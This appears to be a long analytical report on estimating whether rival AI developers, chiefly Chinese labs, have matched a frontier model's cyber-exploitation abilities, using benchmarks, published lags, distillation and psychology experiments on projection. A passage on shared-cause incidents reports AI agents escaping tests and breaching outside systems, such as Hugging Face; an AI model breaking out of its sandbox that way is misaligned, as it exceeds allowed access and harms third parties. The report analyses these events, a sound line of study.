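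A Security, an Israeli firm, avoided this by building new web applications and planting flaws in them. Its results, from late November, are the newest here. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. Both matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The firm did not test Mythos, and the closed models included cheaper ones such as Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also ran every model inside its own system of four agents, which may have compensated for some of the weaker models' faults.

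Cost probably didn't keep Chinese models from being comparable. Anthropic found that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 could turn two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. A cheap exploit is more worrying when anyone can download the model, but for judging Z.ai's capabilities, it is enough that the company could get the result at a reasonable price.

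### How the predictions did

Stamos's estimate of six months for finding flaws was, if anything, too long. The reports about GLM-5.2 came about three months after his remark, and good evidence for GLM-5.3 came before the end of the year. But he also said that criminals would then be able to weaponise the flaws they found, which requires a different skill from finding them.

If Anthropic's count of complete exploits is the right measure, Z.ai matched Mythos Preview about four months after Mythos Preview was announced. On that measure, Tang's prediction came true months before its deadline, and IAPS and most of Sentinel's forecasters expected a match too late. If the right measure is a whole attack on a network, nobody has shown that a Chinese model had matched Mythos Preview by the end of November. None of the forecasters specified a test that would settle whether a model had matched it.

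GLM-5.3 supports one premise behind Anthropic's prediction. Z.ai called the model's cyber skills "emergent" and said it had not trained GLM-5.3 as a dedicated cybersecurity model. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4 per cent, without a new base model. If Z.ai's account is accurate, much of the skill came from better general training, as Anthropic thought it had with Mythos Preview.

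GLM-5.3 is much weaker evidence that any Chinese developer already had the capability in April. By the time it came out, Z.ai had known for four months that such a model was possible, and the public had been able to use Fable since June. Z.ai might have learned from Fable's outputs, although none of these tests shows that it did. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are better evidence about the spring, and both were clearly behind.

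### What governments could already do

James Lewis wrote for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that the main signals intelligence nations, which he listed as Russia, China, the United States, Britain and Israel, "have likely had similar capabilities for years". He argued that America's main opponents employ thousands of hackers, perhaps tens of thousands, and already succeed so often that Mythos may not make things much worse.

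This is plausible as a claim about results. States have long had the money to find or buy software flaws that nobody else knows about, and IAPS describes a Chinese system that passes newly discovered flaws to the government. In one assessment, Mythos Preview combined four flaws to break through a browser's defences. Anthropic said this would have taken experts weeks, but a government with good experts could wait that long for the same result.

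Lewis does not claim that any government had such a model. He says the states' version was "more expensive and perhaps less universal", so their capability was not comparable. How much the difference matters depends on scale. An agency with 200 specialists working in pairs, each pair taking three weeks per exploit, would produce about 1,700 exploits a year. That may be plenty for spying on ministries and arms makers, but the agency could not search all the software used by a whole country, or produce an exploit overnight for a program nobody had studied. IAPS thinks a state with enough computing power could use AI to find flaws on demand instead of stockpiling them.

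In 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of an operation, according to IAPS. Using an American company's model let that company see and stop the operation. The hackers took that risk, so they probably had no equally good model of their own. But this is evidence about only one group, before Mythos existed, and another agency might have had better tools that it did not share.

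### Unreleased systems

Published tests cover only the models that developers let outsiders use. They can show that Z.ai had a capability by August, but they can't rule out that a Chinese laboratory already had it in May. Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks, and the model must have worked for some time before that announcement.

In July, before GLM-5.3 was released, four ChinaTalk writers forecast how China would handle its first Mythos-level model. One possibility was that the government would keep the full model for itself and its security services while the developer released a weakened version. Three writers gave this a 10, 15 and 20 per cent chance, and the fourth, Irene Zhang, gave it 45. The open release of GLM-5.3 makes this scenario somewhat less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the public would see a good Chinese model released in that case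 too.

Zhang argues that a model would be easier to hide than a mine or a factory. Nobody has a confident estimate of how much AI computing power China has. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show which chips are inside or how much the owner uses them. So many companies train and run models that a secret training run could take place in an ordinary commercial building. Failing to find a suspicious cluster in China is therefore weaker evidence of absence than failing to find a wartime bomb factory was, although a large enough purchase of chips might still reveal a secret cluster.

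She thinks people would be harder to hide. China has a limited number of leading AI researchers, they know one another, and many have worked abroad. If several of the best left their companies and stopped publishing at about the same time, that would be the kind of clue Flyorov noticed in 1942.

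## Calculating the chance that a rival already has it

A developer that has just made something work can roughly estimate the chance that a rival has it too. The estimate depends on how hard the task was, how long the rival usually takes to catch up, and how long each keeps its models hidden. In the worked examples, the lags come from published estimates, but the probabilities are illustrative, and anyone using the method should replace them with their own.

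### Step 1: what a success shows about difficulty

Suppose a developer attempts a task that could be easy or hard, and at first thinks the two equally likely. If the task is easy, the developer has a 0.8 chance of success and its slightly weaker rival has a 0.6 chance. If the task is hard, their chances are 0.1 and 0.05. Before either has a result, the rival's chance is the average over the two possibilities:

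0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325, or about 33%

Then the developer succeeds. The chance of an easy task and a success was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the chance of a hard task and a success was 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. So the probability that the task is easy is now 0.40 ÷ 0.45, or 0.889, and the rival's chance becomes:

0.889 × 0.6 + 0.111 × 0.05 = 0.539, or about 54%

The developer has learned that the task is probably easy, which raises the chance of success for anyone who attempts it, but it has learned nothing about the rival itself. There is still a 46 per cent chance that the rival tried and failed.

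Both figures assume that the rival has tried. If it has not, its chance of having succeeded is zero however easy the task is, and the developer's success does not change that. If the developer thinks it 50 per cent likely that the rival has tried, both figures halve, and the success raises the rival's chance from 16 to 27 per cent. Compton's warning of German bombs in 1943 was mistaken because it assumed that the rival had tried.

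The size of the increase also depends on who succeeded. Suppose a strong developer had a 0.95 chance of succeeding at the easy task and a 0.6 chance at the hard one. Its success is then weak evidence about which kind of task it was, and the rival's chance rises only from 33 to 39 per cent. If two students with a 0.3 chance at the easy task and a 0.01 chance at the hard one succeed instead, the rival's chance rises from 33 to 58 per cent. The two Brown graduates who copied GPT-2 therefore had a good argument when they stressed their own inexperience.

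The same rule works for failures. If the original developer had failed, the probability that the task was easy would have dropped to 0.18 and the rival's chance to 15 per cent. With these numbers, the inference from a failure is nearly as strong as the inference from a success, but only because the developer is assumed to know that it would probably have succeeded at an easy task. Heisenberg's group could not assume that, because its attempt was so small.

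### How often others make the same discovery

Historical studies provide some evidence of how often people invent or discover the same thing independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, such as calculus and the theory of natural selection. They argued that once a society has the necessary knowledge, somebody is very likely to take the next step. In the early 1960s the sociologist Robert Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber studied 264 such cases. Merton concluded that independent discovery by several people was the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries with only one known author were the ones that needed explaining.

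A list of discoveries that several people made independently can't show how common such discoveries are, because it leaves out those that only one person made. It may also include too many, since two pieces of work counted as the same discovery may differ in important ways, or the second discoverer may have heard a hint from the first. But it can also include too few. A scientist who reads that someone else has published a result usually abandons her own work on it, so historians never hear that she was close. Secret discoveries such as GCHQ's may also be missing from the list for decades.

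Comparing Merton and Barber's 179 cases with two discoverers to their 51 cases with three gets round part of the problem. Suppose independent discoverers turn up at random, with an average of *μ* for each discovery. The number of discoveries with exactly *k* discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution, so it is proportional to *μ*ᵏ/*k*!. The ratio of threes to twos should be *μ*/3, which makes *μ* about 0.85. The same formula implies about 420 discoveries with a single discoverer alongside the 264 with more, so roughly two discoveries in five would have had more than one discoverer.

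When someone makes a discovery, the chance that somebody else also makes it independently is 1 − *e*^(−*μ*), or about 57 per cent. This is higher than the proportion of discoveries that are shared, because each shared discovery has at least two discoverers.

This estimate is crude. The formula predicts 11 cases with four discoverers, but Merton and Barber found 17, probably because some discoveries are much easier than others. If famous cases with three or four discoverers were also more likely to be listed, the true *μ* is lower than estimated.

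Even 57 per cent is only the chance that someone else eventually finds the same thing. In only about a fifth of Merton and Barber's cases did the discoveries fall within a year of each other, and in about a third they were ten or more years apart. A fifth of 57 per cent gives about an 11 per cent chance that someone else finds it within a year, either before or after. So the historical record is much better evidence that a capable rival could find the same thing than that it already has. AI companies should match each other's discoveries faster than scientists who had never heard of one another, because they use similar methods and compete on the same tests.

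### Similar results with a shared cause

Similar results are weaker evidence of similar skill when something outside the companies caused them. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that AI agents had entered outside computer systems during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

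An agent can escape a test either because it is very good at hacking or because somebody left an internet connection open. If a contractor makes the same mistake in tests it builds for several companies, those companies may have similar incidents even if their models differ widely in skill. Similar incidents at four companies therefore don't establish that all four independently reached the same level of hacking skill.

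Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a contractor has left its tests open. The chance that a company's agents get out is 50 per cent if it has and 2 per cent if it hasn't, so the overall chance of an incident at any one company is about 12 per cent. A company whose agents have got out should now think it 86 per cent likely that the contractor left its tests open. The chance of a similar incident rises from 12 to 43 per cent at a rival that uses the same contractor, but stays at 12 per cent at an equally able rival that uses a different one.

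The company would therefore be right to warn a rival that shares its contractor. But if the rival then finds the same kind of incident, that wouldn't be good evidence that their agents are equally skilled. To judge that, someone would have to know who built each test, what connections were open, and how hard it was for the agents to get out.

Companies can also disclose incidents close together even when the incidents happened far apart. Once one company has announced a break-in, others have a reason to search their own records and can expect less embarrassment from announcing their own. Anthropic's incidents began about three months before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, but the public heard about Anthropic's later.

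### Step 2: how long the rival usually takes

When two developers have a record of matching each other's results, the lag between them is usually a better guide than a guess about difficulty. Suppose a rival's lags in matching a developer are normally distributed, with an average of six months and a standard deviation of three months, so about two-thirds of them fall between three and nine months. On the day the developer succeeds, the rival already has the capability only if its lag on this result is zero or less. Zero is two standard deviations below the average, so the chance is about 2 per cent. Seven months later, the lag only has to be seven months or less, and the chance is 63 per cent.

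For close rivals with an average lag of half a month and the same standard deviation, the chance starts at 43 per cent. A negative average means the rival is usually first.

| Position of the developer that has just succeeded | Rival's average lag | Chance that the rival has it on that day | Three months later | Seven months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear leader | 6 months | 2% | 16% | 63% |
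| About level | 0.5 months | 43% | 80% | 98% |
| Follower | −4 months | 91% | 99% | over 99% |

A known leader should therefore infer less about its rivals from its own success than a follower should, because the leader usually develops a capability before anyone else. In August 2026, Z.ai could reasonably have assumed that the leading American companies already had every capability GLM-5.3 had, but an American company could not have assumed the same about Z.ai. A follower still has to check that the leader wanted the capability, because a leader may not have tried to build something it could build, as with Google and GPT-3.

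The chance on the first day depends heavily on how much lags vary. If the standard deviation is five months, the chance is 12 per cent instead of 2. A developer that is unsure of the average lag should use a larger standard deviation to account for that uncertainty.

An average lag can also mislead when a result arrives earlier than the developer expected. If it arrived seven months ahead of the developer's own trend because of something the rival lacks, the expected lag becomes 13 months, and the chance that the rival has it seven months after the developer did falls from 63 per cent to 2 per cent. If the cause was a general improvement that every laboratory was making, the ordinary lag still applies. The main uncertainty in forecasting when others would match Claude Mythos Preview was which of these causes applied.

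A lag estimated only from results that the rival eventually matched shows how long a match takes if one happens. For a new kind of task, the developer should therefore multiply the chance calculated from that lag by the chance that the rival succeeds at all. With the 54 per cent from the first step, the chance after seven months falls from 63 to 34 per cent. An average lag on a general index of ability needs less correction, because rivals have eventually passed most earlier scores on such an index.

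### What the published lags measure

The most useful figures for the United States and China come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January 2026 on. The two averages cover different periods and different groups of models, so they don't by themselves show that China has narrowed the gap by three months.

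In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put the American lead in AI at "somewhere in the order of six months or so", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He credited the lead mainly to chips, saying that China makes only about 4 per cent as many as NVIDIA, although smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 per cent. Counting only a rival's own resources can therefore greatly understate what it can use.

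Estimates for single models and particular skills vary more. The American agency CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, about as good as the eight-month-old GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to newer American ones, while The Cipher Brief says DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released V4. CAISI also thought the gap was widening, but an independent index showed it roughly constant.

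| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese behind American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, 4 to 14 in range |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind closed models, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind leading American models | about 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight behind closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
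| Sullivan, October 2026 | China behind the United States | about 6 months |

UK AISI's estimate of the gap had fallen since 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* quotes a technology executive who extrapolated from this decline that "soon there won't be a gap at all". Later evidence has not supported this prediction. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry of Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

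By late November 2026, several reports suggested the gap was growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and that Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases because it lacked chips. It cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and says this could grow to nine months. The nine-month figure is a forecast that assumes distillation also becomes harder, and the lags that Epoch AI, CAISI and UK AISI had measured for 2026 models were all shorter than that. The article also mentions an Epoch AI finding of a six-to-seven-month gap in "intelligence". This is probably Barry's result, which covered only cyber ability.

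Other reports give the gap in points or percentages, which can't go into the calculation. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the gap was the smallest yet. The 3% comes from a test called LiveBench, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. That difference could be a few weeks of progress or most of a year, depending on how fast the top score is rising. Scores also bunch together when a test gets too easy for the best models.

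Points on Artificial Analysis's index are just as hard to convert. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported scores of 60 for GLM-5.3 and 63 for Claude Opus 5. Three months later, Tom's Hardware reported 47 for the best Chinese model and 65 for the best American one. American companies had released better models in between, but Artificial Analysis had also changed how it calculates the index, so the 3-point and 18-point gaps are not directly comparable.

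Even on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap between open-weight and closed models looks larger in points than in months. Open-weight models were four months behind on average, but they were also 8 points behind, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart. Both figures can be right because the best score rises in jumps. An open-weight model may reach last winter's best score just before a closed model moves well past it.

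### Distillation

A rival can shorten its lag by training on the outputs of the model it is trying to match. Just Security reports that in February 2026, three leading American developers disclosed that others had been collecting their models' outputs on a huge scale. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

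On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six Chinese companies, said that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy, and concluded that it gave them "significantly shorter AI development timelines". They also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released Kimi K3 about five weeks after Fable became publicly available, so if this is right, a rival can use a new model's outputs very quickly. Kimi K3 still did not match Mythos, a close relative of Fable, at building exploits, so a rival that quickly copies some of a model's skills may not copy them all.

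Beijing rejected the claims, and The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* quotes an analyst at the Asia Society who called them "still contested allegations". The advisory has at least one problem. It says that DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Epoch AI's records date GPT-5 to August of that year and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to September. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions of V3, but not for the original R1. The advisory is therefore better evidence that distillation was widespread than of how much it contributed to any particular model.

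*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentary, cites an attempt to measure how much distillation shortens a rival's lag. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, which should have given it a lead of about 13 months. The institute put the actual lead at about six and a half months and attributed the difference to distillation. If the lag has a standard deviation of three months, the chance that a rival has matched a result after seven months is 2 per cent with an expected lag of 13 months and 57 per cent with one of six and a half. The 13-month figure can't have been observed, though, because Chinese companies have had American models to learn from throughout. Better engineering might also explain some of what the institute attributes to distillation.

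Distillation matters most for predicting what a rival will have soon, because the rival can't copy an unreleased model. If much of a rival's speed comes from copying, its average lag is a poor guide to whether it already has what a developer has just achieved privately. The developer should expect the rival to start catching up at release, or earlier if someone gains unauthorized access.

A lab that tests a rival's service should check whose model is answering. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot in September of passing some of their users' requests on to Claude. If a rival's service does that, the lab may be measuring Claude. It can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and running it itself.

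### Step 3: models that outsiders have not seen

Published lags compare release dates, or sometimes the dates when developers first announced their results. To get the lag between working models inside the companies, one has to correct for both hold-back times:

internal lag = release lag + own hold-back time − rival's hold-back time

OpenAI held back GPT-3 for about four months and DeepMind held back Gopher for 11, which gives 18 + 4 − 11 = 11 months.

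On the day a developer first succeeds, a rival's secrecy makes it more likely that the rival has caught up only if the rival holds its models back for longer than the developer does. With a release lag of six months and hold-back times of two months each, the internal lag is still six months and the chance of a match is still 2 per cent. If the rival instead holds models back for five months and the developer still for two, the internal lag is three months and the chance is 16 per cent. If the developer holds back for five months and the rival for two, the internal lag is nine months and the chance is about 0.1 per cent. Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, was therefore right to tell The Cipher Brief that because China has models outsiders can't see, the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest".

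The calculation is different on announcement day, when outsiders usually start asking, because the rival has by then had the developer's whole hold-back time to catch up. The developer's hold-back time cancels out, and the rival has a match if its own hold-back time is at least as long as the release lag. In the example with hold-back times of two months each, the chance of a match on announcement day is 9 per cent.

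This assumes that the release lag stays the same when a developer holds a model back for longer. That should be true for a rival that copies released models, because it can't start until the release. An independent rival keeps working in the meantime, so holding the model back for longer shortens the release lag.

There is little evidence on how long developers hold back working models before release. According to Epoch AI's table, OpenAI published results for o3, a reasoning model, on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, nearly four months later. OpenAI held the model back for at least that long, since it must have worked before OpenAI could publish its results. For GLM-5.3, the public record includes the planned two-week delay in releasing the weights, but not the date the model first worked.

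The choice of date can matter more than the choice of benchmark. In July 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which scored 145.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to o3's 146.8. This was a little over three months after OpenAI released o3. The gap grows to seven months if it is measured from OpenAI's first o3 results in December 2024, assuming that version was as good as the released one.

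Judging by the known examples, hidden models seem at least as likely to lengthen the American lead as to shorten it. Chinese developers could be secretly level despite a release lag of seven months only if they held their models back seven months longer than American developers do. If the Americans wait four months, the Chinese would have to wait 11. That is possible, since DeepMind waited that long with Gopher, but it would be odd for companies that win users by releasing open-weight models quickly. A government that never meant to release its model could hide it for any length of time, and a release lag is no evidence about such a model.

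In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026), Qian wrote that evaluations had consistently shown for a year that Chinese models were behind, but people in Washington still worried that China had some secret advantage. She argues that they often mistake resources for capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips that its developers lack. Her argument makes a hidden Chinese lead less plausible, though it can't rule one out.

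With current lags, the calculation gives a rough answer for an American developer on the day it announces a new capability. The standard deviation is again three months. The inputs are guesses, except for the published Chinese lags of four and seven months and the forecast of nine.

| Rival | Release lag | Rival's hold-back time | Chance that the rival has it on announcement day | Six months later |
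|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close American rival | 0.5 months | 2 months | 69% | 99% |
| Chinese developer, short lag | 4 months | 0.5 months | 12% | 80% |
| Chinese developer, average lag | 7 months | 0.5 months | 2% | 43% |
| Chinese developer, long lag | 9 months | 0.5 months | under 1% | 20% |
| Chinese developer that hides its models | 7 months | 6 months | 37% | 95% |

The forecast ranges from 20 to 80 per cent depending on which published lag is used. The choice of lag matters much less for the chance that a Chinese developer already has a match on announcement day, which is unlikely under all three. The hold-back time has a larger effect on that chance, which rises from 2 to 37 per cent when the hold-back time is raised from half a month to six months. An American company that wants to know what a Chinese rival has now would therefore learn more from the date the rival finished training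 its last model than from another benchmark score.

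## Experiments on judging others by oneself

A developer often has few facts from which to calculate a rival's chances. It can fill the gaps from its own experience, a habit called social projection. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) reports that the psychologists Katz and Allport noticed this habit in 1931, when they found that students who admitted to more cheating also expected more of it from others. More than a hundred studies followed. Those on choices and opinions are relevant to judging whether a rival has tried to build something, and those on quizzes and contests to judging whether it would succeed.

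### The false consensus effect

In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse and still get their course credit. Each decided privately and then estimated how many others would agree to wear the board.

| Sign | Students who agreed | Average estimate by those who agreed | Average estimate by those who refused |
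|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at Joe's | 70% | 61% | 43% |
| Repent | 50% | 64% | 23% |

Averaged over the two signs, students who agreed estimated that 62 per cent of others would too, while students who refused estimated that only 33 per cent would agree. This difference is the false consensus effect, in which people who make a choice think it is more common than people who make the opposite choice do. The effect can occur even when people do not overestimate how common their own choice is. For example, students who agreed to advertise Joe's underestimated how many others would.

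The effect also appeared when 104 students only imagined the request. Those who said they would agree estimated that 61 per cent of their peers would too, while those who said they would refuse estimated that 30 per cent would agree. Another 320 students read stories about everyday choices, such as whether to contest a speeding ticket. Students who chose an option estimated that it was more common, by 17 percentage points, than those who rejected it did.

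Ross and colleagues also asked what each choice revealed about a person's character. Students who had refused to wear the sandwich board drew stronger conclusions about someone who agreed than about someone who refused. Students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. If a developer with the same habit had pursued a line of research, it would look for a special reason why a rival had skipped it, but would need no reason to believe that the rival had pursued it too.

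### One's own answer as a sample of one

Both groups of students were estimating the same number for each sign, so at least one group must have been wrong. But people can reason well from little evidence and still be wrong. In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that a person's own choice is a sample of one, and that even a sample that small should change their estimate considerably if they know nothing else.

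Krueger and Clement explain his argument with an urn of 100 red and blue chips in which every mixture is equally likely. Before anyone draws a chip, the best estimate is that 50 per cent are blue. Someone then draws a blue chip. This is more likely to happen with a mostly blue urn, so the estimate should rise. After *k* blue chips in *n* draws, the best estimate is very nearly:

(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

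One blue chip gives an estimate of 2/3 and one red chip gives 1/3, so two people who reason perfectly from one chip each can differ by 33 percentage points. The students in the sandwich-board experiment differed by 29 points, with estimates of 62 and 33 per cent, so their disagreement is not evidence that they reasoned badly.

The formula also shows how quickly one's own choice loses value as evidence about others comes in. Suppose a developer has tried a new training method and has no idea how many similar laboratories have done the same. By Dawes's argument, its own choice should raise its estimate of the chance that any one of them has tried it by 17 points, from 50 to 67 per cent. If it already knows that two out of eight such laboratories have tried it, its own choice raises the estimate for another one by only 6 points, from 3/10 (30 per cent) to 4/11 (36 per cent).

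All this assumes that the rival laboratory is similar to one's own. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested how much similarity matters by asking people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average fellow student at their graduate school, or their own spouse. He then compared the weight they gave their own attitudes with the weight that would have produced the most accurate predictions.

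Of the participants, 65 per cent would have predicted better by projecting more. They seemed to have trouble finding other useful information and applying it consistently, so their own attitudes were often the best guide they had. But 63 per cent of those who predicted consumers' attitudes projected too much, compared with 16 per cent of those who predicted fellow students' attitudes and 24 per cent of those who predicted their spouses'. If developers behave the same way, they will tend to rely on their own preferences too little when they judge a similar company and too much when they judge a foreign intelligence agency.

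### Ignoring good evidence about others

Dawes's argument justifies projection only if people give their own answer no more weight than anyone else's. To test this, Krueger and Clement asked 97 students whether they agreed that "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", and what percentage of people would agree. Each student then saw on a computer the answer of another student, supposedly picked at random, and estimated the percentage again.

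A random student's answer is as informative as one's own, but students' own answers made a difference of 21 points to their new estimates, and the other student's answer made a difference of 9.5. When the two answers conflicted, they should have cancelled out, but students who agreed with the statement still estimated 59 per cent agreement, and those who disagreed estimated 47. Students also expected the other student to project, and were about right on how much, but they didn't correct for their own projection.

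In another experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and imagined meeting participants who had all agreed to wear the sign, first one, then three, then 20. After 20, the urn formula gives 96 per cent for a student who would also have agreed and 91 for one who would have refused. The students estimated 67 and 52 per cent. They may have doubted that 20 people in a row would agree, which could explain why both estimates were so low, but not why they were still 15 points apart.

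These students probably weren't following Dawes's reasoning even when their estimates fitted it. People seem to give too little weight to a single observation unless it is about themselves. When 97 others estimated the share of blue chips in an urn, three-quarters of them stayed at 50 per cent after drawing one blue chip.

Warnings did not help much. Krueger and Clement had 122 students estimate what percentage of people would agree with each of 40 personality statements. They told some students about the bias, showed some the true percentage after every estimate, and did both for others. Every group still showed the bias. Yet students who stopped projecting altogether would have done worse, because what little accuracy they had came from projection. The correlation between their estimates and the true percentages was only 0.07, and it fell to 0.01 once the researchers controlled for the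 students' own answers.

A developer that has just succeeded risks continuing to assume that its rival made the same attempt, even after receiving good evidence that the rival didn't. Some Soviet officers who visited American laboratories in 1991 may have made this mistake.

### Expecting to win when everyone finds it easy

Experiments on contests suggest the opposite. In *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People's Optimism in Competitions*, Windschitl, Kruger and Simms (2003) asked 89 students how various events would affect their chance of finishing in the top half of a class. 45 students thought it would help them if the instructor added ten points to everyone's final score, though this can't change anyone's rank. And 70 thought that an exam meant for graduate students would hurt their chances, though their classmates would take it too.

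In the next experiment, 50 students met in pairs and prepared to play each other at trivia. They estimated their chances of winning in each of 30 categories, half easy, such as fast food chains, and half hard, such as baroque music. One player in each pair has to win, so the estimates should average 50 per cent in every category. Another 160 students did the same, except that half estimated their opponent's chance instead of their own. In a third version, 54 students imagined playing either a stranger or a friend.

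| What students estimated | Easy categories | Hard categories |
|---|---|---|
| Own chance, first experiment | 63% | 19% |
| Own chance, second experiment | 55% | 25% |
| Opponent's chance, second experiment | 48% | 57% |
| Own chance against an imagined stranger | 62% | 31% |
| Own chance against an imagined friend | 56% | 45% |

The students knew that their opponents would find the same categories easy. In the second experiment, they rated their own knowledge of the easy categories at 4.9 out of 7 and the opponent's at 5.0. For the hard categories, the ratings were 2.1 and 2.5. They had sensibly projected their own knowledge onto the opponent, but they mostly ignored the opponent's rating when they estimated their own chance of winning.

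Developers who think like this will misread any change that affects the whole field. Each laboratory will feel that its lead has grown when better chips make a task easier for everyone, and will fear that the others are ahead when the task is hard for everyone. A developer could go from fearing its rivals to feeling safe from them just because its own work went well. Compton's swing from fearing a German bomb to doubting a Soviet one fits this pattern, but he was judging different countries and had other reasons for both views.

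Two findings from these experiments suggest a partial remedy. Asking about the opponent's chance cut the difference between easy and hard categories from 30 points to 9, so "What can the rival do?" is probably a better question than "Are we ahead?" Imagining a friend also reduced the difference, from 32 points to 11. Similarly, American physicists may have predicted the Soviet bomb better than Groves did partly because they knew their Soviet colleagues.

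Similar mistakes turn up in experiments on business decisions. *Overconfidence*, by Collins, describes one in which people deciding whether to enter a market gave too much weight to their own strengths and too little to their competitors. Too many entered when the industry looked easy, and too few when it looked hard. In an earlier experiment by Camerer and Lovallo, people who chose to compete on skill seemed to forget that their opponents had also chosen to and also thought themselves skilled. The companies that train the most capable AI models have selected themselves in much the same way, so a developer that compares itself with an average technology company will underestimate these rivals.

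### Easy and hard quizzes

People can overrate themselves on easy tasks even when they pay full attention to their rivals. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) gave 82 people, mostly in their twenties, 18 quizzes of ten questions each and paid them according to how they ranked. Before each quiz, participants expected on average to score 5.4, and they expected the same of a randomly chosen earlier participant. They estimated both scores again after taking the quiz but before seeing the answers.

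The average score was 8.9 on the easy quizzes and 0.7 on the hard ones. Participants overrated themselves relative to the other person by about half a point on the easy quizzes and underrated themselves by 1.4 points on the hard ones. They made almost no error on quizzes of medium difficulty.

Moore and Healy explain this by what people know. Someone who has just taken a quiz has a fair idea of her own score and a much poorer idea of anyone else's, so her guess about others stays closer to what she expected beforehand. If she knows her own score exactly, her best estimate of another person's is:

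*w* × expected score + (1 − *w*) × own score

Here *w* is the share of her initial uncertainty about a score that came from differences between people. The rest came from the difficulty of the quiz. If she expected 5, scored 9, and *w* is one half, she should guess that the other person scored 7. That guess is two points too low if the quiz was easy and the other person also scored 9, and two points too high if the quiz was ordinary and they scored 5. She did nothing wrong in either case, because she can't tell from her own score whether the quiz was easy.

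"Easy" here means easier than expected. A developer that solves a problem reputed to be hard is therefore like someone who expected 5 and scored 9. The model predicts that the developer will raise its opinion of its rivals, but by less than it raises its opinion of itself. The increase for rivals will be too small if the success came from something every laboratory has, and too large if it came from a method only that developer has. Where laboratories have similar staff and methods, *w* is small, and the estimate for a rival should be close to the developer's own result.

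The evidence for the model is mixed. In four experiments by Grieco and Hogarth, it predicted people's estimates of their own performance well. But when people compared themselves with others, the experiments showed no overconfidence on easy or hard tasks, and extreme underconfidence when people had several alternatives to choose from. The claim that people overrate themselves on easy tasks is therefore less certain than the quiz results alone suggest.

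### From students to developers

The experiments together suggest that a successful developer will tend to overestimate the chance that a rival has tried and underestimate the chance that it would succeed if it did. These errors can offset each other. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the rival has tried and a 70 per cent chance that it would then succeed, so the chance that it has the capability is 28 per cent. A developer that puts the two figures at 60 and 45 per cent gets 27 per cent, which is almost right. But if it then learns for certain that the rival has tried, it will raise its estimate only to 45 per cent instead of 70. It is safer to estimate the two chances separately and look for evidence on each.

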